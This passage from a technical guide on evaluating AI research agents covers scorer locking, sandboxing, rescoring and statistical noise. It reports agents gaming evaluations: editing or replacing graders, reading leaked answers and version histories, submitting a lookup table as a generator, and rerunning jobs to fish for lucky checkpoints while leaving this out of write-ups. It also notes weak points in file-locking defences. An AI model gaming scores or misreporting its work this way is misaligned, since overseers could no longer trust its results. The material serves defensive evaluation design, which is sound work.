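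| | OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.7%, or 0.4% if the code also had to run |
| AutoExperiment, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% with one function missing, 9.6% with two |
| | GPT-4o | 35.3% with one function missing, 8.5% with two |

These models are all out of date, so the table is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The results are more useful for understanding scoring.

GPT-5's one success in ResearchGym depends on how the scores are combined. The task, explaining a model's predictions on time series, had two main metrics. The agent scored 0.589 on one, above the withheld method's 0.463, and 0.525 on the other, below even the baseline's 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues count the run as beating the withheld method because they average the ratios for the two metrics.

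Correct measurements can also be combined into a false claim. In another task, Claude Code tested two versions of a method for matching images with text. One version scored 79.0% at finding text for an image and 0.1% at finding an image for a text. The other scored 0.1% and 79.26%. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. The team noticed and threw the result out.

Scoring the parts of an experiment separately makes it harder for an agent to get credit for a lucky conclusion. Across the agents in EXP-Bench, the average score was 20.6% when the only requirement was to avoid forbidden shortcuts, such as using placeholder data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. One weakness is that o3-mini was both the judge and the model behind the top-ranked agent.

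The AutoExperiment results suggest that errors compound. If an agent had a 36.5% chance of getting each function right and the chances were independent, it would get two right about 13% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got two right 9.6% of the time. Real experiments depend on many functions, so a fairly high success rate on single functions is weak evidence that a whole experiment is correct.

### Locking the files

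Once the pipeline has passed its tests, the team lists the files that must not change, computes their fingerprint and records who may change them. The Hugging Face project did this on a large scale. Hugging Face gave an agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, up to 11,000 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time to find the best mixture of training data for a model with about two billion parameters. The baseline was a mixture that people had developed over more than 200,000 H100 hours.

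The agent could choose data sources and their proportions, filter them, change their order, import new ones or generate more. It could not change the model, the training procedure or the scoring. Each run took about 38 hours on eight processors. A small program checked every 30 minutes whether a job had finished and, if so, started a new agent session. The agent then read its notes, studied the scores and planned the next run. It trained 19 models this way.

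The frozen list had 39 files, including the model, the optimizer settings, the trainer, the metric definitions, the list of library versions and the agent's own instructions. It also included the code that removed benchmark pictures from new data, because a change there could let test examples into training. Before launching each job, the system computed a single fingerprint of all 39 files and compared it with the expected value. If the two differed, the system did not start the job and stopped the loop until a person had inspected the change.

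The team also froze the inputs to each run. When the agent submitted a run, the system copied the exact list of training examples and fingerprinted it, and the trainer checked that fingerprint before the first training step. The system recorded the Git commit that produced each run.

These measures guard mainly against accidents. The team removed write permission from the frozen files, but the agent worked under the same user account that owned them, so it could have restored the permission with one command. Preventing deliberate tampering would take stronger barriers, such as separate accounts or machines.

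Freezing protects only the files on the frozen list. In three sessions, the agent asked a person to change the program that generates new training data. In a later session, it noticed that this program was not on the list. It added the feature it wanted, wrote nine tests and confirmed that the frozen files were unchanged. The project's rules let the agent write helper code that only produced training data, and the change did no harm because no generated data went into any of the mixtures. But a team could leave a more sensitive file off the list by mistake, so builders should check the unfrozen files as carefully as the frozen ones.

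### A frozen grader that rejected correct answers

ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice questions, and the agent's models kept doing worse on it than expected. The agent saw that many rejected responses began with the correct letter. It guessed that the explanations after the letter were lowering the scores, so it ran experiments training models to answer more briefly. The results made no sense, so it read the grading code.

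The grader accepted "B" alone and "B." followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and then an explanation. The agent then checked the other benchmarks and found a similar fault in two that test question answering on documents. In those, an answer of "4" got full credit, but "4." got only half because of the period.

On the agent's advice, Drugov and colleagues scored every run again. In the fifth experiment, the corrected grader reversed the ScienceQA result:

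| ScienceQA grader | Baseline | Experiment 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 64.6% | −4.6 points |
| Corrected | 76.0% | 77.6% | +1.6 points |

A faulty scorer can make a comparison unfair even when every model is scored with it. Here the fault cost the baseline 6.8 points and the new model 13.0. The new model presumably put a line break after the letter more often, so the difference in their scores partly reflected layout.

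The 1.6-point win is also uncertain. The agent had calculated that a run's ScienceQA score fluctuated late in training with a standard deviation of about 4 points. It probably calculated this before the correction, so the faulty grader may have caused some of the fluctuation. Even so, one comparison at one moment in training can't establish a difference of 1.6 points. It is clearer that the original 4.6-point loss was false. The correction did not change which of the 19 runs was best overall.

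The agent found the fault because it could read the scoring code. If the team had hidden the scorer, the agent might have spent more 38-hour runs on a problem that didn't exist. Read access also has a risk, since an agent could copy benchmark questions into its training data. The team thinks the arrangement worked well in this project, and suggests that a second model could inspect requests for generated data in future.

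### Two winners from the same scores

The frozen code produced 19 scores for each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model partway through training. Hugging Face deliberately left the agent to decide how to combine them. The rule it settled on uses 11 of the 19 scores:

$$A = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11}\;\frac{1}{3}\sum_{t \in \{14,15,16\}}\frac{s_{k,t}}{b_k}$$

Here $s_{k,t}$ is the run's score on metric $k$ after $t$ thousand training steps, and $b_k$ is the baseline's score on that metric after 16,000 steps. The researchers used a simpler rule, the plain average of the ten benchmark scores at one checkpoint.

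The best run was number 11 by the agent's rule and number 5 by the researchers' rule. Run 5 raised the average from 58.8% to 62.8% by the researchers' rule, a relative gain of 6.8%. It was only 4.9% better than the baseline by the agent's rule.

Neither rule is wrong. The agent's rule divides by the baseline, so it gives more weight to gains on benchmarks where the baseline is weak. A rise from 30 to 33 counts as 10%, while a rise from 80 to 83 counts as less than 4%. The researchers' rule treats both as 3 points. The agent also counted one benchmark twice, because that benchmark has two scores and no overall one. But averaging three checkpoints makes the agent's rule less sensitive to fluctuations in a single run.

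The bigger problem is that the agent kept changing its formula for the overall score after seeing results. It first used all 19 scores, which counted one benchmark seven times. Later it repeatedly changed which checkpoints it averaged. Its reasons were sensible, but an agent that can choose the formula after seeing results can also choose one that favors its preferred run. A team that wants a single winner should freeze this formula along with the metrics.

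### Correcting a frozen pipeline

Freezing a pipeline preserves any errors in its scorer, so the team needs a way to fix them without letting the agent make the changes.

The agent should be able to report a fault by giving an example of a wrongly scored answer, the score it received and the score it should have received. The agent should not fix the fault itself. An honest fix and a corrupt edit can look alike because both may raise the agent's score, so someone without a stake in the result needs to tell them apart.

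Agents' reports will also tend to be one-sided, because an agent has little reason to look for faults that raise its scores. People should therefore check samples of both the answers the grader accepts and those it rejects.

People then decide whether the report is right and, if it is, write the correction. They should add the reported example to the scorer's tests, along with wrong answers that the new version must still reject. For example, a hasty fix for ScienceQA might accept any response whose first letter matches the correct option, which would count "Both seem possible" as a choice of B.

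The corrected scorer needs a new version number. Inspect Evals, AISI's collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, gives each task a number and a letter, such as 2-C (*Task Versioning*). The number goes up when new results may no longer be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when people have to run the task differently. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without such labels, people may mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, would attach to every verdict the version of the work under test, the version of the checker and the environment in which it ran.

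Finally, the team rescores every earlier run, including the baseline. If Hugging Face had applied the new grader only to experiment 5, it would have compared 77.6% with the old baseline score of 69.2%, and the gain would have looked like 8.4 points instead of 1.6. Rescoring takes little compute if the team has saved every model's answers. If it has saved only the models, it must run them again, and if it has saved neither, it must retrain them first.

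Rescoring can introduce new errors. Liu studied this in τ²-bench, a benchmark related to TAU-bench. One correction was sound and publicly announced, and it moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another release changed the scoring criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks, with no warning that scores were no longer comparable. When Liu rescored 800 old conversations under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

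The worst case involved four files of telephone-support tasks. The rescoring program did not recognize the type of agent that had produced them, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the agent had used. The scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The program printed warnings about individual actions but still returned a final score. Liu recommends that such a program stop when too many replayed actions fail, and that teams publish the changes for each task. Rescoring a few runs whose results should not change would also help.

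Another problem with a public pipeline is that old numbers stay in circulation. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings to its pages, but they did not change the archived results. Anyone who had already downloaded the data would not see the warnings. Liu therefore suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the dataset itself.

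### The cost of building and upkeep

Careful construction takes a lot of expert time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the company's coding benchmark. Research tasks may take more or less time, but at that rate 100 of them would take one person about two years.

Automation reduces the work but gives less assurance. Kon and colleagues produced 461 tasks by having AI systems extract the experiments and find the relevant code, then having people do a light check. Kim and colleagues got a large supply of tasks by removing functions in different combinations, with 275,990 ways to remove five. But those tasks all come from four codebases, so one undetected fault could affect thousands of them.

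Measuring the noise floor can also take a lot of compute. Running the Hugging Face baseline with five different seeds would take 1,520 processor-hours, about 14% of the agent's whole budget. Teams on large projects will be tempted to skip this step, even though every later comparison is harder to interpret without it.

A pipeline still needs maintenance once it is in use. *Position* describes an evaluation system whose output format changed 13 times in five weeks, each time because a later analysis needed information that the system had not recorded. Pipelines also need updates when libraries change, download links stop working, or better agents find correct answers that the grader does not recognize.

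This effort is easiest to justify when many experiments share one pipeline, as in an automated search that runs for weeks. For a single experiment, reading the agent's code closely may take less work and catch more errors. That may change as models improve. Garikaparthi and colleagues expect stronger models to get better at preparing codebases, because removing a known method is easier than inventing a new one. People would still need to write the scorer's tests, since a model that misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both the scorer and its tests.

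## Keeping the scoring code and test data out of the agent's reach

A scorer that passed all its tests can still give a wrong number if the agent can edit it, even if the agent has no bad intentions. In the land-use example, the scorer might crash because the agent's new model returns labels in an unexpected format. The agent then edits the scoring script to skip any photograph that causes an error. If the model would have mislabelled most of the skipped photographs, the reported accuracy rises.

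Anyone who receives the new accuracy can't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from the edit. The number may be right, but someone has to inspect the script to find out, and a pipeline that needs this after every run saves little work. Some edits are much worse. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on securing coding benchmarks, mentions a test by the evaluation organization METR in which a model replaced the evaluator with a placeholder that accepted every submission. According to NIST, the ability to run code gives agents many new opportunities to solve tasks in unintended ways. Written rules against changing the scorer, like those in autoresearch, don't prevent an agent from changing it.

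### Protecting the scorer and the data

The team can keep a clean copy of the scorer outside the agent's workspace and compute every official score with that copy. The agent can have its own copy to read and run, which helps it find faults like the one in the ScienceQA grader. Changes to the agent's copy don't affect the official score.

Restoring the original files before scoring has a similar effect. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating. CAISI found that several models had edited the tests used to grade them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. These edits never worked, because the scoring system restores the test files before grading.

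An agent can train on the held-out data even if the scoring code is intact. The safest arrangement is to keep the test files out of the agent's workspace. If they have to be there, the system can block access to them while the training script runs and log each attempt to open them.

### What each protection stops

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested these two protections separately and together on three small tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, recognizing objects in photographs, and classifying the sentiment of sentences. For each run, their system made a fresh workspace with the data, a training script and a scoring script. The agent proposed edits, and the system applied them, ran both scripts and logged which files the scripts opened. It also computed a reference score to compare with the reported one.

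The system counted a mismatch between the two scores as cheating only if there was also direct evidence, such as a changed fingerprint for the scoring script or a logged attempt to open test files.

Atinafu and Cohen ran this under four access regimes. In one set of runs, a fixed script tried to corrupt the scorer and read the test data. In another, ordinary agents were told to improve the metric but were not told to cheat.

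| Access regime | Scripted tampering with the scorer | Scripted reading of test data | Runs in which an ordinary agent corrupted its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Succeeded every time | Succeeded every time | 50% |
| Only the scorer locked | Stopped | Succeeded every time | 0% |
| Only the test data blocked | Succeeded every time | Stopped | 50% |
| Both protections | Stopped | Stopped | 0% |

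Each protection stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other, so a team needs both. The scripted attacks ran 120 times per regime with each of two models, but repeating a fixed script mostly confirms that the protections work as programmed. A more inventive attacker might find a way to cheat that the script did not try.

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, but they tampered with the scorer in half of their runs. Where the scorer was unlocked, reported scores were often well above the reference scores, so at least some of the edits inflated them.

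The 50% figure may be a poor estimate of how often any one agent cheats. Each group of 240 runs combined 120 runs from each of two agent types, and both language models produced the same rate. If every run had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 would involve tampering only about 5% of the time, and seeing this in group after group would be very unlikely. A simpler explanation is that one agent type tampered in every run and the other never did, in which case 50% reflects how many runs each type got. The published rates pool the two types, so they can't confirm this, and rounding may hide small differences.

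The models were also very weak by current standards. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion. Stronger agents may be more likely to use test data, as some did in *Into the Unknown*.

Atinafu and Cohen ran 960 controls to check for false accusations and found none. However, the control agent made no edits. An agent that repaired a real bug in the scoring script would be a harder test, because they count any change to that script as attempted tampering. The controls do support the decision not to treat a mismatch between the two scores as proof of tampering, since the scores disagreed in 11 of the 240 control runs with everything open.

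Locking the scorer increased the median running time by about 25 to 31% with ordinary agents. At that rate, an overnight search that would otherwise fit 100 experiments would fit 76 to 80. In the controls, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to ordinary agents triggering more rounds of scoring. If so, the added time should be a much smaller share of a project in which each training run takes many hours.

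Their file log could also miss files opened by other programs, because it ran inside the process it was monitoring. They recommend having the operating system enforce the restrictions instead.

### A scorer that relies on the agent's code

Some pipelines have an official scoring script that relies on a metric computed by the agent's code. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 published machine learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat each paper's result. The official script calls the `evaluate()` function in the agent's submission and compares the metric it returns with the published one. Locking the official script is therefore not enough, because the agent controls the code that computes the metric.

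Moukpe and colleagues made up for this with several checks. One program scans the submitted code for signs of typed-in results. Another looks for evidence of real training, such as a saved model of plausible size and a log in which the error falls over time. Language models then read the code and the record of the run.

These checks are reasonable, but nobody measured how often they miss cheating or flag honest work. One rule treats the word "dummy" as suspicious, yet "dummy variable" is a standard term in statistics. A legitimate but very small model might also fall below the minimum file size.

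*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming problems, measured such errors by comparing three kinds of detector with human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Programming problems are easier to judge than machine learning experiments, so *DeltaML-Bench* would need its own comparison with human review.

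The share of runs that the *DeltaML-Bench* checks flagged depended heavily on the scaffold, which is the program that manages the model's tools, memory and next steps:

| Model | Time limit per run | Flagged with a standard scaffold | Flagged with the team's ARG scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 hours | 33.3% | 0% |
| | 12 hours | 47.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 6 hours | 10.9% | 0% |
| | 12 hours | 9.4% | 0% |

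The ARG scaffold explores several solutions in parallel and analyzes failed attempts before trying again. None of its 576 scheduled runs was flagged, which is unlikely to be luck. ARG may have made agents less inclined to cheat, perhaps by giving them better ways to recover from failure. It may also have led them to cheat in ways the checks did not recognize. Scoring the trained models with independent code would have helped to separate these explanations. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which of ARG's features mattered, and they warn against concluding that it prevents gaming.

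### Running the agent and scorer on separate machines

A scorer often has to run some of the agent's code, because only that code can run the agent's model. It is safer to take predictions from the agent's code and compute the metric elsewhere.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by AISI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio in which agents had 12 hours to build and train copies of published biology tools. Each attempt used two pods, which are isolated computing environments with their own processors. The agent worked in one, and the other held the test data and scoring code. The agent could measure its progress on the data it had, but it could not reach the test data or get a test score before it finished.

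When time ran out, the system shut down the agent and every program it had left running, so that no background program could keep changing the model after the deadline. The scoring pod then ran the agent's prediction code under an account with few permissions and no access to the answers. For the most complex tool, this code saved its outputs and a separate trusted program evaluated them. The system also stopped any leftover processes before it calculated the final score.

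It fingerprinted the submitted files before and after scoring and rejected any submission that had changed. These fingerprints, unlike a fingerprint of the scorer, establish that the model the team scored is the one the agent submitted, which matters if someone later wants to score it again.

*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation in a system where several agents search for better solutions to 22 machine learning tasks. Private scorers run outside the agents' workspace, and the system restores the protected scoring files before each validation. In the language-modelling task, the location of the validation text appears blank inside the agents' sandbox, while the outside scorer reads the real file. When agents write game strategies, the system builds a clean scoring directory each time and protects the opponent's code as well as the scorer's.

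Separate machines don't remove every risk, because something still has to pass from the agent to the scorer. According to *Who Grades the Agent?*, each file, program or effect that an evaluator examines is a path from the agent's work to its score. For example, an unusual output might crash the program that reads it, or one test case might interfere with another. Of the frameworks the paper compares, all of which run the agent's code, only SplitBench has a design that rules out both of these problems as well as forged results. Teams that use other frameworks should accept only the simplest possible material from the agent, such as a list of predictions in a fixed format.

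### Answers left in the environment

Even if a team isolates the scorer, it can still leave an answer among the agent's own files. This is a form of the "solution contamination" that NIST warns about. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one cybersecurity challenge in a configuration file they had permission to read, where somebody had included it by accident.

Version histories can also leak answers. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix bugs that people have since fixed, and some copies of the code included a record of later changes. CAISI found Claude Opus 4 viewing some of those changes, though not the fix for the bug it was working on. Similarly, if a team builds a research pipeline from a published paper and removes the paper's method from the current files but not from the version history, an agent could find it there.

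Agents can also find answers on the internet. CAISI allowed network access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used that access to get a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix, one that already contained the solution. On another benchmark, GPT-5 found published walkthroughs.

These successes were rare. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that agents looked up answers in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs on the cybersecurity challenges and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The true rates could be higher, because the tool used to search the logs may have missed cases. The models tested are also now old, and unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common in the same logs.

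Network access matters even more when a research task uses a public dataset. Blocking the test files achieves little if the agent can download the same labels. Muthupandiyan and colleagues let agents connect only to approved sources for installing software, and give the scoring pod no network access. *MELD* disables network access while candidates for its image and language tasks run. An approved list still needs checking, because o3 got its newer library through an ordinary package installer. The team can avoid this problem by installing fixed versions of everything in advance, but this limits which tools the agent can try.

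Scoring code can reveal information too. *Scientist World* (2026), which describes an environment for AI scientists, tells agents to keep the scoring code for the training and test sets in separate folders that don't import from each other. Otherwise, a later agent that reads the training scorer could follow an import and learn how the test data was split or scored. The rule is sensible, but it is only a written instruction, so a program should check that neither folder imports from the other.

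Before starting an agent, the team should search everything the agent can read for known answers, including hidden files and version histories. A text search for the solution would probably have found CAISI's mistake, but it would not find an answer in another form, such as a trained model left over from an earlier test, so someone also needs to look through the list of files. Hamin and Edelman also recommend reviewing transcripts of what agents did, using AI tools to reduce the work.

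### Correct scores from flawed experiments

Isolation makes a score much harder to falsify, but a correctly scored model can still come from a flawed experiment. One *ReproBAIT* task was to train a model that generates new protein backbones, the chains of atoms that give proteins their basic shape. The metric was the percentage of backbones that passed a computer test of whether a real protein could fold into that shape.

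The published tool scored 95%. Over six attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 85% and 100%, but 86% to 98% of the backbones in each attempt were nearly identical to known proteins. The agent had submitted a lookup table of existing structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. The scorer worked properly, since natural proteins can fold, but the score did not measure what the task asked for.

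Muthupandiyan and colleagues caught this by comparing the outputs with a database of known structures. The low cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs was also a clue. At the team's hourly rate, it corresponds to about 1.4 hours of processor time per attempt, compared with nearly 12 for Claude Opus 5. But low use is only a reason to look more closely, because GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the other two tasks early.

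Claude Opus 5's results had a less obvious problem. Its best two attempts scored 55% and 57%, but almost none of the backbones contained a beta sheet, a common structure that 98 of the published tool's 100 backbones had. Backbones without sheets may pass the folding test more easily. The agent had trained a model, but it covered only a narrow part of the task. Secondary metrics, such as the share of backbones with a beta sheet, are worth adding to any pipeline whose main metric has an easy shortcut.

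Held-out data can also influence an experiment without the agent seeing it. *MELD* appears to use its private scores both to guide the search and to choose the result it reports. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good land-use models with a true accuracy of 79% and gets each one's score on the same 1,000 test photographs. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 82% by luck. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. *MELD*'s comparisons with other systems are probably fairer than its absolute scores, because every system had the same number of scored attempts. *ReproBAIT* avoids the problem by using the test data only once, at the end of each attempt.

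A comparison can be unfair even when both numbers are right. *DeltaML-Bench* measures improvement against the score published in the original paper. Its human checkers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each codebase and confirmed that training would start, which is usually too little time to check whether the original method still reaches that score. Some apparent improvements may therefore come from the change of computers rather than the agent's work, and moving the scorer to another machine would not reveal this.

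## Re-running an experiment and deciding whether the numbers agree

Suppose an agent reports a score of 0.986 bits per byte for a language model, and a team that runs the same code on a clean machine gets 0.989. The agent may still have reported its result correctly, because training code rarely gives the same score twice. The team can't interpret the gap until it knows how much the score varies between runs of the same code.

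### Why the same code gives different scores

The most familiar cause is a change of seed. The team could reuse the agent's seed, but it would then learn only the result for that seed, which may have been lucky.

Different hardware can also change the scores. A processor rounds after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two types of graphics processor (GPU) may order the additions differently, and the small differences in the totals can grow over thousands of training steps. Scores can also rise and fall late in training, as they did in the Hugging Face project, so stopping a little earlier or later changes the result.

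The same trained model can get different scores on different types of GPU. When Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) scored the same weights on a different type of GPU in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, the result moved by up to 0.0045 bits per byte. The scores of three copies of one of their models, trained with different seeds, had a standard deviation of only 0.0004. A team that scored its baseline on one type of GPU and a new model on another could easily mistake the effect of the hardware for an improvement in the model. To detect small differences, Wu and colleagues scored both models in the same session, so that any shift affected both equally.

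The choice of test examples is another source of error, which re-running can't reveal. If a land-use model labels 79% of 1,000 test photographs correctly, the standard error from the choice of photographs is about 1.3 percentage points. Every re-run uses the same photographs, so the scores may agree closely and still differ from the model's accuracy on photographs in general.

### Testing whether two scores differ

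Let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same method. If the team has $n_1$ runs of the baseline and $n_2$ runs of the agent's method, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is:

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

A common rule is to treat the difference as real if it is larger than two standard errors. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that both methods vary by about the same amount.

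For example, say five runs of a baseline average 0.990 bits per byte, with $s = 0.003$. An agent changes the training code, runs it once, gets 0.986 and claims a gain of 0.004. The standard error is $0.003 \times \sqrt{1/5 + 1}$, or about 0.0033, so two standard errors are about 0.0066. The claimed gain is smaller than that, so the team can't confirm it, but they can't reject it either, because the data fit anything from a loss of about 0.003 to a gain of about 0.011.

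The rule can raise a false alarm, by finding a difference between two methods that don't differ, or it can miss a real difference. When the methods don't differ, a cutoff of two standard errors gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the agent's method really is better by 0.004, the team has only a 22% chance of detecting it with these six runs. Raising the cutoff to three standard errors would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.3%, but also cut the chance of detecting the gain to about 4%. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to do more runs or make the runs less noisy.

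| Baseline runs | Runs of the agent's method | Two standard errors | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0060 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0038 | 54% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.0028 | 80% |

Extra baseline runs barely help when there is only one run of the new method, because most of the uncertainty comes from that run. About nine runs of each method give an 80% chance of detecting the gain (80% power), which is a common target. Smaller gains need far more runs, about 35 of each method for a gain of 0.002 at the same power.

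These figures treat $s$ as known, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. An estimate of 0.003 from five runs is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.009. To allow for this, the team should replace the multiplier of 2 with one from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for five runs. The claimed gain would then have to exceed about 0.009. An estimate from three runs, like the 0.0004 that Wu and colleagues measured, is even less certain, and the true value could be almost 0.003.

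The same formula can check a reported score against a re-run with a new seed. With one reported run and one re-run, two standard errors are about 0.0085, so a reported 0.986 is compatible with a re-run of 0.989 and even with one of 0.994. A single re-run can therefore expose a grossly false number but not a slightly inflated one. If the team re-runs the experiment with the agent's seed on the same hardware, the scores should match much more closely, and even a small gap needs an explanation.

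Failing to find a difference doesn't establish agreement, because the fewer runs a team does, the less likely it is to find a difference. To claim that two methods perform equally well, a team should first decide how large a difference it can tolerate, then check that the whole range of plausible differences falls within that limit. With nine runs on each side and a limit of 0.004, the two averages would have to be within about 0.0012 of each other.

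### Why a fixed percentage is a poor substitute

Accepting any re-run within a fixed percentage of the reported score, such as 1%, can hide a real improvement. In the example, 1% of 0.990 is 0.0099, more than twice the claimed gain. With that tolerance, the team would always conclude that the agent's method scored the same as the baseline, even after a hundred runs had established that it was better. AutoExperiment's 5% tolerance would be about 0.05, or more than 16 times $s$. That may be adequate for finding a badly broken function, but not for judging a small improvement.

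On a noisier task, the same percentage can be too strict. Suppose a model averages 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. A 1% tolerance allows a difference of half a point, so about 86% of correct re-runs would fail.

The verdict can also depend on whether the team compares accuracy or error rate. If accuracy falls from 97% to 96.1%, the relative change is less than 1%, but the error rate rises from 3% to 3.9%, a relative change of 30%.

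### Choosing the best of many runs

The two-standard-error rule assumes that nobody chose the run because of its score. If an agent runs a method 20 times and reports the best result, that result will beat the method's own average by about $1.87s$, or 0.0056 in the example. A method no better than the baseline would therefore appear to give a larger gain than the 0.004 the agent claimed, and its best run would have about a 30% chance of passing the team's test against the five baseline runs. Seven tries would produce an expected gain of 0.004 by luck, and a hundred would produce about 0.0075.

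Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, measured this effect in their own competition entry. Their model read three statements about an image and had to pick the true one. They trained it with one seed on four amounts of data, and error seemed to fall as they added examples, up to 2,600. After the competition, they trained the model again with three new seeds at each size.

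| Training examples | Error with the original seed | Average error with three new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

The apparent benefit of more data disappeared. The 3.5% result was the best of all 16 runs, and it was 0.57 points better than the average for new seeds at the same size. The best of 16 runs is expected to beat the average by 1.77 standard deviations. Hoque and Hossain found a standard deviation of 0.31 points at that size, which makes the expected advantage 0.55 points, so luck could account for the whole difference.

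With the original seed, the improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had looked statistically significant, since the 95% interval for the reduction in error was 0.1 to 2.0 points. That interval accounted for variation from the choice of test questions but not from the choice of seed, so it was too narrow to support a claim about the training method.

A loop that keeps every apparent improvement makes this kind of choice at each step. Suppose a change makes the model worse by 0.003 and the noise in the measured difference is also 0.003. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and the loop will then keep it and record an average gain of about 0.0016. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in each setting were real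 improvements, so the loops had many chances to keep harmful ones.

Luck can also make a loop reject good changes. If the current best version scored unusually high by chance, a later version that is actually better may not beat that score. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this effect, but they did not isolate it from other causes.

An agent can make the problem worse by deliberately searching for a lucky result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation set among the known ways research loops raise a score without improving the method.

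### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, caught two leading models trying to get lucky runs in its InnovationEval evaluation. The evaluation was meant to test whether an agent could carry out a whole research project and make a discovery comparable to one by human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

The agents had to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training on text. They started from a strong baseline and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up. The human-designed technique used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose it because the paper was too recent for the two main agents,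 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to have learned about it in training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Epoch expressed each result as a share of the human gain. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 53.5 would have achieved 35% of that gain.

Neither agent came close to SDPO. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, and Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of real time and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%.

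After struggling to make progress, both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

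The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. They are unsure how far the behavior reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but conclude that a person would have to check every result carefully.

A locked scorer would not have prevented this, because each rerun could be scored correctly. The reruns would have been good practice if the agents had reported the averages. An agent that picks the best run and an agent that measures its noise floor may launch the same jobs, so a checker needs to know which results the agent reported and how it chose them.

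Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not credit existing work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO," and Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change added little to the score. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that the agents had trouble implementing ideas, not only inventing them.

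This task shows that a hidden result stops being a fair test of discovery once models have learned about it, and that scoring can't distinguish a rediscovered method from a remembered one. A single task with one human baseline can't establish how well AI systems do research in general.

### Repeating the winner with fresh seeds

The remedy is to log every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, then test the chosen method again with new seeds. The system that launches the jobs should write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out. A reader who knows that a result was the best of 20 can at least compare the claimed gain with the 0.0056 that luck would produce.

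Fresh runs give a much better estimate of the gain because a lucky seed's advantage doesn't carry over to other seeds. Once the agent has settled on its code, the team sets aside the score that led to that choice and runs both the baseline and the new method with seeds the agent did not choose. If nine fresh runs of the method average 0.989 and nine of the baseline average 0.990, the gain is 0.001, well below the 0.0028 needed. The report should give that result instead of the original 0.986.

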